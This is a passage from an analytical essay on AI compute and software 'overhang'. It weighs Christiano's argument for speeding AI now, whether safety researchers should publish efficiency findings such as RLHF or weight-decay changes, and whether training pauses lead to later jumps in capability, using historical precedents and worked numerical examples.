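This weakens the 2023 argument, because a software success that attracts money for chips brings hardware forward too. If compute normally grows fourfold a year, investment that doubles the stock of chips puts hardware half a year ahead of schedule. Christiano mentioned the view that momentum makes faster progress now lead to faster progress later, but he thought theory and the previous ten years of AI both supported the opposite view. The years since then have given the momentum view more support. Second Thoughts describes a feedback loop at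 OpenAI and Anthropic in which success brings in investment, customers and talented staff, which lead to further success.

OpenAI also presents its work on software and hardware as a single strategy. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026) describes a system that includes chips, data centres, models and products, and argues that AI progresses fastest when all of them improve together. If a company advanced every part equally, c would be zero, because c averages zero over all forms of progress. The speed-up would then fail Christiano's test, no matter how valuable later time was.

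A later slowdown may still restore some of the lost time. AI companies have grown partly by taking manufacturing capacity from other products, and they can't do this forever. Second Thoughts reports a forecast that AI will take most of the world's production of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, in 2026 and 69% of it in 2027. It also describes a common expectation that AI will use most of the production of advanced chips by 2030, after which computing capacity could no longer grow at its present rate. Christiano predicted this kind of slowdown, which would help if AI became dangerous only after the slowdown had begun. If AGI comes before 2030, much of the slowdown may come too late.

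Developers also leave few chips idle. In August 2026, after early evidence that its model GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI moved the model into more secure environments. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell 59.2% in the following week, and increases for other models offset about 85% of the fall. Companies that can reassign chips this quickly don't need safety researchers to find more uses for them.

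The value of waiting has also changed. In 2023, Christiano could treat the period of very powerful AI as still in the future, with each day of it worth at least two days in 2023. The Next Web reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day its human staff worked. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

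If the valuable period has already begun, a day lost now is worth nearly as much as a day gained later, so v is close to 1. Speeding up would then help only if each day lost now added more than a day later, which exceeds even the most favourable estimate Christiano considered.

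## Publishing or withholding efficiency findings

Safety researchers who don't want to speed up AI may still find ways to save compute while working on something else, and must then decide what to do with these findings. Finding a method, using it and publishing it each affect the risk of a sudden jump differently, though arguments about overhangs often treat them as a single act.

### Finding, using and publishing

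An efficiency finding that stays in a researcher's notes adds to the software overhang without changing how anyone uses their chips. Only the researcher and the people they tell can exploit the finding, and outsiders such as governments get no warning.

If a developer scales up the method in-house, its own spare compute shrinks and its models improve, while other developers gain nothing directly. Outsiders may learn of the improvement only when a product is released, and some models may never be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. According to a summary in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026), people at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or whether to train them at all. Parekh adds that a 36-hour research run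 inside a laboratory can use 31 million tokens (pieces of text), while a customer on a $200 monthly plan gets about 3 million in the same time. So even customers with access to a model may not see what it can do with plenty of compute.

Publishing an efficiency method lets every developer with enough chips and skilled staff apply it using their spare compute. Outsiders, such as governments and independent evaluators, get no head start because the finder's rivals learn about the method at the same time. A government or evaluator would get a head start if the finder told it first.

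A developer can also give away part of a secret just by showing a strong result, since rivals sometimes only need to learn that something is possible. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hobbhahn and Räuker cite EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, which claimed without any measurement that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release happened the moment the paper came out.

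Releasing a model's weights, the numbers set during training, differs from publishing efficiency findings. People who download the weights get the model's abilities without paying for training, but they don't necessarily learn how to train a better one. According to Patience (2026) in *Patience on AI*, Meta released a closed frontier model in October 2026 and three days later gave away the weights of another, which has 816 billion parameters and runs on two desktop computers.

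### Who gains from a published method

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown built a simple model of who benefits when AI becomes more efficient. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, they write

p = f(b)

where b is the compute a developer spends on training, p is the performance of the resulting model, and f stands for the algorithms of the time. Better algorithms raise p for every b. This has an access effect, because a developer can reach a given performance with less compute, and a performance effect, because a given amount of compute now buys higher performance. Better chips have the same two effects per dollar. Between them, chips and algorithms cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

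Suppose a large developer trains with 10²⁷ operations and a small one with 10²⁶. A dangerous capability, X, appears at an effective compute of 10²⁷ operations, and a more dangerous one, Y, appears at 10²⁸. Someone then finds a method that is ten times as efficient at every scale.

| Who uses the method | Large developer's effective compute | Small developer's effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10²⁷ (has X) | 10²⁶ (has neither) |
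| Only the large developer | 10²⁸ (has X and Y) | 10²⁶ (has neither) |
| Only the small developer | 10²⁷ (has X) | 10²⁷ (has X) |
| Both | 10²⁸ (has X and Y) | 10²⁷ (has X) |

If the finder publishes the method, the small developer gets X through the access effect, while the large one gets Y through the performance effect and stays ten times ahead. If the large developer found the method and keeps it secret, it still gets Y, and its lead grows to a hundredfold. Pilz, Heim and Brown assume for simplicity that everyone has equal access to efficiency gains, but note that private advances could widen the leaders' advantage. Secrecy at a leading developer therefore slows the spread of dangerous capabilities but does not slow progress at the frontier.

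Secrecy also affects how long the world has to prepare for wider access to X. If both budgets stay fixed and public algorithms improve threefold a year, the small developer needs

log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

to reach X without the new method. Publication cuts this to nothing. The 2.1 years are useful only if the large developer tells somebody that its model has X, which is why the paper wants governments to require such warnings.

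Spare compute makes the frontier jump larger. If the large developer can quickly move enough chips to train with 10²⁸ operations, the extra chips and the new method together raise its effective compute from 10²⁷ to 10²⁹ operations. The small developer has no spare chips, so it gets only the tenfold gain from the method. So if a safety researcher publishes a method that the large developer did not have, the large developer makes the biggest jump.

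A method whose gains grow with scale would favour the large developer even more. If the gain is tenfold at 10²⁷ operations but only threefold at 10²⁶, the small developer reaches the equivalent of 3 × 10²⁶ operations and still needs about 1.1 years of ordinary progress to reach X.

The large developer doesn't always benefit most. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* gives the example of reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. After that, better methods could do little for the leaders but still helped everyone else catch up. Some dangerous models may also need very little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3. A small developer could be the first to build a dangerous model of that size, without any warning from a larger developer.

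### Efficiency gains from safety work

Hobbhahn and Räuker mainly discuss acceleration as a by-product of alignment research. A researcher might accidentally discover a more efficient way to train models, or learn to write better prompts or set up a cluster of chips. An organisation might also deliberately improve on the best existing systems and then share its methods only with developers it trusts.

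They describe four attitudes to this:

- Anything that brings AGI closer is bad.
- Some acceleration is an acceptable side effect, especially if safer models also perform best and everyone adopts them.
- Safety-minded organisations should lead, so that they can control who gets the most capable systems.
- Acceleration is good, because alignment is solved or soon will be.

They found none of the first three views clearly better than the others, and thought few people in their community held the fourth. But they thought it was dangerous to build more powerful models just to test safety techniques on them, and compared this to experiments that make viruses more infectious.

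Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most disputed example. People compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Christiano worked on the technique at OpenAI as a first step towards harder alignment problems. RLHF also made language models more useful at a given size, which is an efficiency gain in the broad sense.

Christiano defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He argued that safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so any progress they cause as a by-product should be a small part of the total. He also argued that as RLHF became more valuable to companies, it became more certain that someone else would have developed it. He thought avoiding it would have created an overhang, because people would have underestimated AI for longer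 and then invested more abruptly. He guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, and brought powerful AI a few days closer.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had led to roughly $10 billion in extra AI investment. Among other companies pursuing capabilities, only Anthropic had set up its own RLHF training, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also become much stronger, and that ChatGPT succeeded largely because it was easy for ordinary people to use. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF.

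Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano found plausible. Christiano estimated that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks.

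Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, later provided some evidence that RLHF was harder to replace than Christiano thought. Habryka believed that Microsoft had trained it with the next best technique, and described the result as too badly behaved to be a viable product. However, this evidence depends on another person's guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot. One commenter suggested that the techniques differ only modestly in producing good answers but more in preventing bad ones, which matter a great deal to companies deciding whether to release a product.

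Neither estimate describes a sudden jump. If RLHF did speed up AI by several weeks, it did so mostly by attracting money, some of which paid for more chips.

*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* objects to Christiano's claim that others would soon have done the same work. Few people worked at the cutting edge before ChatGPT, so an idea that seemed obvious to one researcher could have gone unused for some time. The post also argues that small early gains compound. A commenter answered that this doesn't follow if capability grows exponentially. If it grows at a rate k and someone multiplies it by g, every later milestone comes earlier by

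ln g / k

whether the gain comes now or in five years. An early gain does save more time if growth is speeding up, because the field would have needed longer to make the same progress by itself.

The post adds that small accelerations would add up if every alignment researcher excused them. Hobbhahn and Räuker counted 533 papers on AI safety in 2021, or 1.1% to 1.5% of the 35,000 to 47,000 papers on AI in general. With so small a share, safety papers could speed up AI much only if they were unusually useful to developers. Most probably aren't, but RLHF shows that one exception can matter more than how useful the average paper is.

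### Whether safety researchers should publish

Some alignment researchers want the field to stop publishing ideas about AI almost entirely and instead share them privately with trusted people. They expect a public idea to help capabilities more than safety, because far more people work on capabilities. They also think a researcher should not publish an idea even if the harm would be tiny, since many tiny harms add up. But the field has had no good system for sharing ideas privately.

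People who favour open exchange draw the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance. Suppose there are ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, all equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities work, that work would speed up by at most 10%. If they all stopped publishing, safety research could slow down by much more, say 50%. This is a good reason not to hide safety research in general, but a much weaker reason to publish a particular method that could save every developer a large amount of compute.

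Defenders of openness also argue that developers already have more ideas than they can try, and tend to ignore any that come without strong evidence. But efficiency findings usually come with evidence. One defender therefore makes an exception, saying that researchers should think again before publishing if they have found a better way to initialise a network, or a trick that gets more work out of each chip, and have confirmed it in small or medium-sized experiments.

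Other researchers decide case by case. If people would have to discover an idea anyway to build AGI, a researcher can keep quiet until someone else publishes it and then discuss it freely. This does little harm to safety research if the work that depends on the idea can wait. MIRI went further and adopted a policy of keeping its results private by default, because it feared they might speed up AI development.

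Christiano is more favourable to openness. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he made what he called a wild guess that sharing information from evaluations does 5 to 10 times as much good as harm. This information includes the tasks that evaluators set, how models perform on them, and what models do well or badly, along with small improvements in agent design that evaluators can't easily separate from their results. People sometimes cite his guess as support for publishing research generally, which goes beyond what he claimed.

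Christiano's reasons for publishing evaluations of language models don't carry over to efficiency methods. People who build the models already have a good sense of what they can do, so published evaluations mostly inform governments and others outside the field. A more efficient training method is most useful to people who own large clusters, and a government would learn little from it about what AI can do. Christiano also attributed recent progress mainly to larger scale and better efficiency, and thought that detailed knowledge of models' strengths and weaknesses had contributed little. His argument that faster progress now leads to somewhat slower progress later might still favour publication, but he considered it weaker for efficiency than for agents.

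A researcher could announce the size of an efficiency gain without revealing the method. If a government knew that training the same model now took a tenth of the compute, it could lower a legal limit on training compute. But rivals would also learn from a public announcement that such a gain was possible, so warning the government privately would be safer.

### Whether withholding makes a jump less likely

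If a researcher withholds a method, someone else may find it soon anyway. According to Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step, appeared independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI had discussed it internally before training the model. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* uses the same example to argue for silence, because the technique took a few years to spread beyond a small circle, and it claims that this slowed progress drastically. Christiano attributes the delay to few people having access to GPT-3 and to the technique not yet working very well, which would mean that most of the delay had little to do with secrecy.

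A more recent example concerns weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at each step of training. In the usual method, the shrinkage is proportional to the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, makes it fall off faster as the learning rate comes down:

W′ = (1 − λη²/η_max) W − ηU

Here W is a weight before the step, W′ is the same weight after it, U is the update from the training data, η is the learning rate, η_max is its highest value, and λ sets the decay strength. The usual rule uses λη instead of λη²/η_max.

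With this change, a model with 932 million parameters needed 264,000 steps to do as well as the standard method did in 374,000. This gain of about 1.4-fold is equal to roughly seven weeks of progress at 12-fold a year, if it holds at the frontier. The change takes a few lines of code. Apte works at JPMorganChase, a bank, so an agreement among AI companies to withhold efficiency findings would not have covered this paper.

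Keeping the rule secret would have achieved little, because Aaron Defazio had already published it in 2025 for a different reason. Thinking Machines Lab also used a decay step of the same form to train its model Inkling, though the company may have learned of it from Defazio's paper.

A method that stays hidden for years causes a larger jump only if spare compute builds up in the meantime or the method's advantage grows with model size. Apte found that the new rule's advantage generally increased with size in models of up to 932 million parameters. If that trend continues in frontier models, delaying the rule's release would make the eventual jump larger.

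Withheld methods can also pile up. If a developer adopted five separate 1.4-fold gains together, they would multiply to at most 5.4-fold, or about eight months of progress. Some treaty proposals would also let unused methods pile up, because they would leave methods public but forbid developers to use them.

The effect of a leak depends on whether anyone is already using the hidden method. If a leading company uses it, a leak lets rivals catch up but does not by itself advance the frontier. The frontier does advance if rivals have different secrets. For example, if two companies each have a threefold efficiency gain that the other lacks, and the gains combine fully, a leak in both directions triples both companies' efficiency at once.

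Withheld findings can spread when staff change employers. According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), a quarter of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead work on Google's Gemini models, moved to OpenAI in June 2026. People who leave may be barred by contract from taking documents, but they still know which ideas worked and which wasted compute. A steady flow of staff should at least spread secrets gradually, which makes it less likely that many will come into use at once.

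### What developers published in 2025 and 2026

Open-weight developers continued to publish important efficiency methods in detail. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a form of attention that compresses earlier text. With a million tokens of context, the largest V4 model needs 27% as many operations for each new token as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and 10% as much memory to store the earlier text. The report also explains how DeepSeek trained the model, and estimates that the model is about three to six months behind the leading closed models in reasoning.

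Other developers adopted such methods quickly. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven leading open-weight models. GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August 2026, combines a kind of attention that DeepSeek published in 2025 with another kind also used in Kimi K3, a model from a different Chinese company. Muon, a rule for updating a network's weights, first appeared in a 2024 blog post. Apte reports that developers have since adopted it for open frontier models with published recipes and a similar design, including DeepSeek-V4.

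Some of the published methods reduce the compute needed to run models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from a Western open-weight developer, describes training that rewarded the model for solving problems and penalised it for exceeding a token budget. Beam is less capable than the best open models but needs fewer tokens. Anyone who copies the technique can handle more requests with the same chips.

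Nolan cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers about generative AI. The report's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research. The restrictions were reportedly meant to keep competitors from benefiting, and DeepMind can still use the methods itself during an embargo. DeepSeek's own upper estimate of how far it trails the frontier is also about six months.

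A company can be open about its methods and still keep its compute secret. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though new questions and a different set of companies may explain some of the drop. Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use their models. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which all release model weights, averaged 30.

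### What to ask before publishing

A researcher deciding whether to publish an efficiency finding should first consider how soon others would find it. The decision makes little difference if the idea follows naturally from public papers or if several groups are working on the same problem. It matters much more for an unusual idea that others might miss for years.

The researcher also needs to know whether the method's advantage depends on model size. Tests on models of several sizes can show whether the advantage grows with size, but not whether it will keep growing beyond the sizes tested. If the tests show it growing, both publishing and waiting could lead to a large jump in capability, so it makes sense to tell an evaluator or a government before deciding.

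The hardest fact to find out is which developers have spare compute now. If the leading developers have little, or already use the method, publication mostly helps smaller developers catch up, and the main risk is that more people get dangerous capabilities. If a leading developer lacks the method and could quickly enlarge its training runs, publication could push the frontier forward suddenly. A researcher outside the leading companies would have to use rough estimates, such as the ninefold gap for OpenAI, and even one inside would know little about rivals' chips.

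## Whether a pause builds up an overhang

An efficiency finding has more effect when developers have spare compute, and a government-imposed pause could give every developer spare compute at once. Suppose a government forbade larger training runs for a few years while chipmakers kept making more and better chips. When the ban ended, developers could use all the extra compute for training. Opponents of a pause argue that AI would then make several years' progress within months, which might be more dangerous than never pausing.

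People often raised this objection in 2023, after an open letter asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. *Pause For Thought*, a review of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists it among the reasons hardly anyone favoured such a short pause. Most people also thought companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway. A six-month pause would create a modest overhang, though a pause of several years could create a much larger one. If compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles in six months, which equals about three months of ordinary progress at the 12-fold yearly rate used earlier.

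*AI pause will likely backfire* claims that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from fast takeoffs. It treats the abruptness of a takeoff as a matter of degree, so a pause could do harm even if it made later progress only somewhat faster.

### What it takes for progress to jump

In the AI Impacts post *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman argued that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only under two conditions. Developers must be able to return to roughly where they would have been without the limit, and either the limit must end suddenly or someone must evade it. Even then, the limit does harm only if a delay followed by rapid progress is worse than steady progress.

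Stein-Perlman describes two simple models of what happens after a pause. In the catch-up model, an underlying curve keeps rising during the pause, and developers return to it as soon as they are allowed to. In the resume model, progress restarts at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves AI permanently two years behind where it would have been. Under the same models, a company that pauses alone keeps its lead if it can catch up afterward, and otherwise loses a day of its lead for every day it pauses.

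Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in between, and suggests asking how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of that size in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good, compute matters most, and developers could catch up quickly after a pause by buying chips. If it would have been much worse, they would also have to make up for the research and experience they missed.

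AI progress is unlikely to catch up completely after a pause, because the pause would weaken the feedback loop in which better models bring in money, staff and user data and speed up research. But a pause could also make catching up easier by postponing frightening new abilities, which can provoke opposition to AI.

Spare compute can do harm only if a limit ends or someone can evade it. A limit can end abruptly if it has an expiry date, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it for fear that a rival country is pulling ahead. Companies may also evade it by moving abroad. Inspectors could detect training runs above 10²⁶ operations much more easily than runs above 10²⁰, and any fixed threshold becomes harder to police as the world's supply of compute grows. Stein-Perlman therefore advises lawmakers to decide in advance what will replace a limit.

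Some ways of slowing AI don't build up an overhang. If a government makes compute more expensive or slows the spread of ideas, developers have no stock of unused chips to draw on later.

### A two-year pause worked through

Stein-Perlman sketches four curves, one with no pause and three in which a pause is followed by nearly full catch-up, some catch-up or none. Suppose, for illustration, that a two-year pause stops all progress in capability. Any catch-up happens in the six months after the pause, and in the partial case developers recover half the lost progress. When the pause begins, models good enough for realistic safety experiments are one year of ordinary progress away, and dangerous models are three years away.

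| Curve | Speed in the six months after the pause | Models good enough for experiments | Dangerous models | Time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Normal | Year 1 | Year 3 | 2 years |
| Full catch-up | 5 times normal | Year 2.2 | Year 3 | 0.8 years |
| Partial catch-up | 3 times normal | Year 2.3 | Year 4 | 1.7 years |
| No catch-up | Normal | Year 3 | Year 5 | 2 years |

With full catch-up, the pause doesn't delay dangerous AI, and safety researchers lose 1.2 of their two years with good experimental models. With no catch-up, they keep both years and get two more before those begin.

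In the partial case, researchers gain 1.33 years before the experimental models arrive and lose 0.33 years afterwards, so the pause helps unless a later year is worth more than four earlier ones. Christiano guesses that a later year is worth two earlier ones for technical safety work. At that ratio, the pause neither helps nor hurts if developers recover about two-thirds of the lost progress.

How much developers recover depends on what the pause stops. At the rates used earlier, two years of normal growth multiply compute by 16 and algorithmic efficiency by 9. If a government banned all AI research but chip production continued, developers could recover the growth in compute but not the growth in efficiency. They would recover 56% of the lost progress (log 16 / log 144), a little below the break-even point.

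A cap on the size of training runs would allow more catch-up, because researchers could keep improving their algorithms under it. AI could return almost completely to its old trend after the cap ended. A commenter on RobertM's post against the overhang argument made the same distinction and guessed that banning only the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem. The commenter added that such a ban would let new companies learn what the leaders knew and start competing when it ended.

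These curves leave out how many copies of an AI the chips could run. If a pause delayed dangerous AI by two years and the stock of chips still grew fourfold a year, there would be 16 times as many chips to run it on. A pause can therefore enlarge the overhang in chips for running AI even if training never catches up.

### The search for precedents

Jeffrey Heninger, also of AI Impacts, looked for similar pauses in the history of other technologies. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Heninger reports going through several hundred graphs from the 135 entries of the Performance Curve Database, most of which track a technology's cost and output, and from 21 case studies in AI Impacts' research on sudden progress.

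Heninger looked for cases of steady growth followed by a pause and then a burst of growth back to the old trend. A case counted as a precedent for an AI pause only if something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, caused the interruption and better inputs drove the recovery. Engines are the main input for fast cars, as chips are for AI.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Drivers set no new record until 1947 and made little further progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, and private buyers could get these engines more easily after the Boeing 707 airliner entered service in 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and the record rose extremely fast for two years.

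Even this example was an imperfect match, since the record didn't quite return to its pre-war trend and soon stalled again. Few people had much reason to pursue the record, and even the most expensive cars cost only tens of millions of dollars. Heninger suspects that someone would have tried a jet engine sooner if the record had mattered more. AI companies would be much quicker to use a newly available input.

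On a graph, progress in fibre-optic cables looked even more like an overhang, with steady growth, a pause and a full return to trend. Heninger excluded them because the pause had a technical cause. Each generation of cable usually needed one major change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it came late and brought a larger improvement. Progress in particle accelerators also slowed as each design reached its limits and sped up when a new design replaced it.

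These cases are weak evidence of how a law would affect AI, but they are relevant to efficiency research. They resemble the earlier example of an AI method that stalls until someone finds a better one, and they show that a technology can stall for technical reasons and then return quickly to its old trend.

Heninger also considered Prohibition, when the United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industrial methods improved during those years and other countries kept producing alcohol, so drinks might have become much cheaper once the ban ended. Heninger found no comparable price data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before, which doesn't suggest a sharp fall in prices.

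Heninger concluded that an overhang after an AI pause was plausible but shouldn't be the default expectation. The search is only weak evidence for this, because governments rarely stop a technology and then let it resume without restrictions. Heninger doesn't say how many of the graphs contained a pause with an outside cause. The search therefore shows that such recoveries are rare in the history of technology overall, but not how often they follow that kind of pause.

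### Why a pause might not end in a jump

AI Impacts suggests that examples are lacking partly because governments seldom lift restrictions completely. When a temporary ban nears its end, the people who won it are still there, while the industry that opposed it has less money and influence. When bans do end, other rules often replace them. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. After a conference at Asilomar the following year, strict guidelines replaced the ban, and the rules are still tighter than before 1974.

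Another explanation is that new technologies depend on hype. If people expect a ban to last, investors move their money elsewhere and students choose other careers. The money might return soon after the ban ended, but the skilled staff would take longer to replace. This explanation fit AI better in 2023 than it does now, because a cap on training would leave today's leading companies with products and paying customers. Investors might still lose interest in building more data centres.

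Finally, a pause can slow progress in the technology's inputs. Fast cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so the long halt in the land speed record didn't slow engine development. But AI companies buy a large share of the world's advanced chips. If they bought fewer, chipmakers would have less money and less reason to improve their chips.

How much a pause reduces demand for chips depends on what it forbids. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and a cap on training would not necessarily reduce that use. A pause that also banned running advanced models would cut demand much more, so the stricter pause might leave a smaller overhang.

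In *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, RobertM argues that a pause would slow several inputs at once. This supports the same conclusion, since any of those inputs could become a bottleneck afterwards. RobertM calls the shortage of AI hardware at the time strong evidence that such bottlenecks would prevent a sharp jump.

The shortage shows that chip supply can fall behind when demand grows quickly. But it happened while developers were buying chips as fast as they could. During a pause, factories would have time to catch up, as long as someone kept buying their chips.

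Heninger also used nuclear power as a comparison. US reactors became steadily cheaper to build in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power say looser rules could make reactors ten times cheaper, which would return costs to their 1960s level. Catching up with the old trend would require costs to fall by a factor of about a million, which even supporters don't expect. Heninger acknowledged that the trend would probably have ended even without the stricter rules.

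### Warships, reactors and cheaper inputs

Commenters on Heninger's post proposed other precedents. One was the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the construction of battleships until 1936. Aircraft kept improving during those years. When the United States entered the Second World War, it could build aircraft carriers to use them, and its carrier fleet grew about eightfold by the end of the war. (The commenter counted a small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one.)

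Heninger looked into the example and consulted a writer on naval history. The available figures suggested an overhang in the US navy and perhaps the Italian navy, but not in those of the other great powers. However, the figures were too unreliable for a proper test, with some off by up to a factor of ten. Heninger thought the size of a navy mostly reflected the danger of war. Another commenter agreed that the United States would have built many carriers in any war with Japan, with or without the treaty.

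Because of the war, the example is poor evidence about technology, but it shows how a limit might end. Countries could abandon an AI treaty because they feared one another, and they would then have the motive and the money to build as fast as possible. This would meet Stein-Perlman's condition that the limit ends suddenly.

Another commenter thought nuclear power was an example of an overhang after all, because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. If governments relaxed the rules, construction would start slowly, because the industry has lost workers, mines and factories, and speed up once it had replaced them. The commenter didn't expect costs to fall a millionfold, since the price of materials alone would keep them higher than that. So recovery can be slow even when there is a large stock of unused designs, which is how RobertM expects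 AI to behave.

Some inputs to AI would become cheaper even if AI development paused. One commenter expected transistor prices to keep falling as manufacturers gained experience, and expected engineers to develop chips better suited to AI. Developers could use both when the pause ended, though the commenter accepted that AI would still be less advanced than it would have been without a pause. Another commenter suggested studying what happened when the patent on an important input expired and its price fell quickly. This would test how fast an industry responds to a cheaper input, but not whether governments ever lift their bans.

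### Whether caps push developers towards efficiency

The naval treaty also gave governments a reason to make each ship more capable. American engineers improved their ships' performance within the weight limits, while other countries exploited loopholes or misreported their ships' weight. A cap on training compute could similarly give AI researchers a reason to get more capability from the compute they are allowed.

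A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post argued that developers had neglected difficult efficiency gains because adding compute was an easier way to improve their models. A cap on compute might lead them to look for fundamentally more efficient methods. Some of these might also work well at large scale, so AI could be more capable when the cap ended than it would have been with the same compute and no cap.

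Stein-Perlman doubted this. Developers could shift staff or money from scaling to algorithms, but Stein-Perlman didn't think the staff were interchangeable enough or that a lack of money was holding algorithmic research back. If developers could easily have made more algorithmic progress, they would already have done so. Some improvements also appear or pay off only at large scale, so a cap would hinder them.

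The commenter replied that a cap would change which improvements researchers looked for, even if the amount of research stayed the same, because a team planning to use twice as much compute asks different questions from a team that expects no more for years. The commenter thought AI companies had been slow to adopt less precise arithmetic and had paid too little attention to RWKV, an alternative to the Transformer that seemed cheaper to run. Stein-Perlman answered that the argument would hold only if searching for efficiency under a cap produced methods that scaled better, and if companies were not already doing that search.

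DeepSeek's later use of less precise arithmetic shows that the commenter had identified a real way to save compute. But DeepSeek did this without a worldwide cap on training runs, which supports Stein-Perlman's view that competition is reason enough to look for such savings.

A cap might also slow efficiency research, because researchers need compute for their experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much they have needed. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett went back to the paper that introduced it, added up the operations used in all its experiments, and recorded the speed of the hardware.

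The two measures can differ greatly. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's memory needs across many chips, took a negligible number of operations to develop but used hardware as fast as about 50 H100 chips. The Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations to develop, on a single machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Nine of the 36 improvements took a negligible number of operations, often because they did the same calculation more efficiently and needed no full training run to show they worked.

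Barnett then asked which improvements would have been possible under a compute cap. A cap at the total compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. Barnett concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Compute caps may slow efficiency research more in future, as the research comes to need more compute. Among improvements that took more than negligible compute, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year and hardware speed about 2.1-fold. If this continues, the typical improvement in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might slow efficiency research, though it would still be 10 to 100 times below the resources used to train leading models in 2025.

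These figures come from published successes, so they leave out failed experiments and many of the later tests that showed a method worked at scale. They also exclude post-training and the unpublished methods of closed companies. Barnett notes that researchers short of compute would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. They might also turn to methods that need less compute, as Stein-Perlman's commenter expected. But the data come from a time when leading developers had plenty of compute, so we can't tell from them how large that shift would be.

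Counting improvements also treats them all as equally important, but Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured gain came from a few methods that work best at scale. The most important of these is the Transformer. Researchers could have invented it under either of Barnett's caps, but they would have had more trouble seeing its value.

This suggests how a cap could add to a software overhang. If an efficiency method works below the cap, developers can adopt it at once, and AI improves gradually during the pause. Gains that need more compute than the cap allows are delayed until it ends. In the tests by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design rose from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. If a cap had kept developers at the lower level, lifting it would have released a further 3.7-fold gain from a method they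 already had. At 12-fold growth a year, that gain equals about six months of progress, in addition to any gain from the extra chips.

### The dispute in 2026

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres in the United States. The usual overhang objection is weaker against this kind of pause, which limits the supply of compute itself. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, opposed such a pause in *Press Play To Continue*.

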